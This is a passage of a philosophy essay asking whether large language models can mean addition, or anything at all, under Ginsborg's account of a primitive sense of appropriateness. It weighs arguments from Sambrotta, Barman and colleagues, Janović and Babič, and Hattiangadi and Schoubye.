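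Those who think a model's signals could count as a sense of appropriateness can also argue that a functional test is the only one we have for anyone. We believe the child has the attitude because she is surprised at "43", insists that "42" comes next, and goes on to learn the concepts that her counting prepared her for. If a model behaved like this, and its internal states played the same part as hers, it would seem arbitrary to credit only the child with the attitude.

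Leibo and colleagues propose that people also act by completing patterns, which would make people and models more alike. Ginsborg could accept this as an account of why people say what they do and still maintain that their sense that it is appropriate is something further. But she would then have to explain why a person who completes patterns has this sense and a model that does so doesn't.

One reason for treating the evidence differently is that people have written many protests like "No, 42 comes next", and a model trained on this text could produce them whether or not it had the attitude they normally express. A small child has had far fewer examples to copy, so her protest is better evidence of that attitude.

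Another reason comes from Tanswell and Berg's *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025). They argue that mathematicians can assume their colleagues extend a concept as they do, because people have very similar biology and culture, and long experience has shown that differences are rare and easy to correct. We can make a similar assumption about the child, and take her "42 comes next" to express what it would express if we said it. We can't assume this about a language model, which Tanswell and Berg compare to an alien intelligence. These considerations should make us less confident that a model has a sense of appropriateness, but they don't show that it has none.

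### Conforming to a rule and following it

Some philosophers answer no on more general grounds, arguing that language models conform to rules without following them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions on whether models mean anything. The positions differ partly in whether they attribute semantics to plain language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both.

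Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends an article that uses Brandom's theory to argue that language models don't understand language. On this theory, making a claim commits the speaker to defending it or withdrawing it when others challenge it. When adults correct a learner, they treat her as answerable in this way. Sambrotta argues that training on human feedback only adjusts statistical patterns, without treating the model as answerable.

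Chatbots do offer reasons, and they often retract what they have written when a user objects. Sambrotta regards this as simulated assertion and calls the results "degenerate speech acts", because nobody in the exchange takes on the commitments that an assertion normally brings. He also rejects a comparison with small children who are just beginning to make assertions, because it would require chatbots to have a partial grasp of the norms of inference, and he thinks they respond only to statistical norms about which words occur together.

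Even if Sambrotta is right about assertion, a model could still pass Ginsborg's test. Ginsborg credits her counting child with a sense of appropriateness even though the child can't give reasons for "42" and hasn't committed to defending it. Sambrotta also infers too quickly what a model has learned from how engineers train it. In the trivia experiment, the model's verdicts on its wrong answers did not follow the probabilities it had assigned to the words. It was therefore doing more than repeating which words go together, though this doesn't prove that it was responding to norms.

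Other versions of the argument appeal to a community. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue similarly in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that an ongoing practice holds speakers to a rule, whereas a model under test is held only to a benchmark, a "frozen record" of judgements about fixed cases.

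The contrast is less sharp outside the laboratory, where users correct chatbots all the time and companies can use these corrections in later training. Barman and colleagues also recognise that a community's practice determines which answers are correct but does not explain what capacity produces them. Ginsborg's account is about that capacity, and she does not make the capacity depend on a community.

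Their experiments bear on the other half of her definition, the disposition to give the sum. They tested models on addition with numbers longer than any the models had been trained on. Accuracy was almost perfect up to the trained length and collapsed beyond it. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier work extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. If a system had acquired the rule, Barman and colleagues would expect it to get worse gradually, as limits of memory or precision began to matter.

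If they are right, such a model isn't reliably disposed to give the sum, so on Ginsborg's account it would not mean addition even if it took every answer to be appropriate. People's dispositions are also finite, which is why the finitude objection is a problem for her. But a person with a pencil can usually do sums much longer than any she practised at school. A chatbot can avoid the collapse by running a program for long sums, much as a person can use a calculator.

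Use theories of meaning seem more favourable to models. Horwich thinks a word gets its meaning from an "ideal law" about the circumstances in which speakers accept sentences that contain it. He doesn't require speakers to have any particular feeling or attitude when they use the word. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, apply his theory to chatbots, and distinguish three cases:

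- In explicit rule-following, a system knows the rule and applies it.
- In implicit rule-following, a system follows the rule without knowing that it does.
- In apparent rule-following, a system only behaves as if it followed a rule, as the Earth does when it orbits the Sun.

A chatbot uses most words much as the community does, so it seems to be an implicit rule-follower. Janović and Babič hesitate to call it one because Horwich also considered requiring that speakers be able to correct themselves by acting against their first inclinations. They argue that a chatbot has no additional layer for evaluating what it accepts, and that it revises an answer only when a user prompts it.

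This objection is now much weaker. Models that write out their reasoning before answering often go back and change a step without being asked, and the trivia experiment found an evaluation in the network that differs from the tendency to answer. Horwich also doubted that self-correction is necessary. Janović and Babič allow that the answer could be yes. They suspect that once language models control robots with sensors, it will be easier to believe that use alone gives a machine's words their meaning.

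Ginsborg requires more than Horwich and less than Sambrotta. She requires more than matching the community's use, because an automaton could do that. But she doesn't require speakers to take part in a practice of giving reasons, so a model could meet her requirement without being answerable to anyone.

### If the model means nothing by its words

If none of the signals qualifies, then on Ginsborg's account a chatbot means nothing by "125", even if its answer is a reliable sign of the sum, as the automaton's "Slab" is of a slab. The chatbot also can't make mistakes in the way a speaker can. If it writes "115", we can say that this isn't the sum and that we wanted the sum, but we can't say that it failed to give the answer it was disposed to regard as appropriate. We could ask which function its answers match, but there would be no point in asking whether it means addition or quaddition.

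Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on the claim that meaning is normative, which Hattiangadi rejects. They argue that only a speaker's intentions can settle which language she is using, and that language models have no such intentions. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. They still accept that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what chatbots write.

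Stone and Stojnić (2026) disagree in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that a proper theory of human language already applies to chatbots, and that chatbots' outputs are meaningful according to it. They point out that even what people say can differ from what they have in mind.

Ginsborg could agree with them in part. She holds that an expression has a meaning only if its users understand it, but a chatbot's readers are users of English too. So "125" on the screen could mean 125 in English, as it would on a calculator, even though the chatbot means nothing by it. This explanation works less well for "boot", since readers in London and Toronto will understand the sentence differently and there is no speaker's intention to settle which reading is correct.

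The reliability of a model's answers is a separate question, because Ginsborg doesn't use the sense of appropriateness to explain what a speaker says. A model without it could be as accurate as a person who has it. Tanswell and Berg's doubt about reliability applies either way. A model might have learned a concept on which 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5, and its past success would not rule this out. They conclude that even a very reliable model gives us only the kind of confidence we get from a probabilistic test of whether a number is prime.

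Part of their case is that models respond strangely and arbitrarily, which is less true of current models than of those they had in mind. But their main point doesn't depend on this. Someone who unknowingly means quaddition is as sure of answering "5" to "68 + 57" as the rest of us are of answering "125". So even if we found that a model took its answers to be appropriate, we would still have to check whether they were right.
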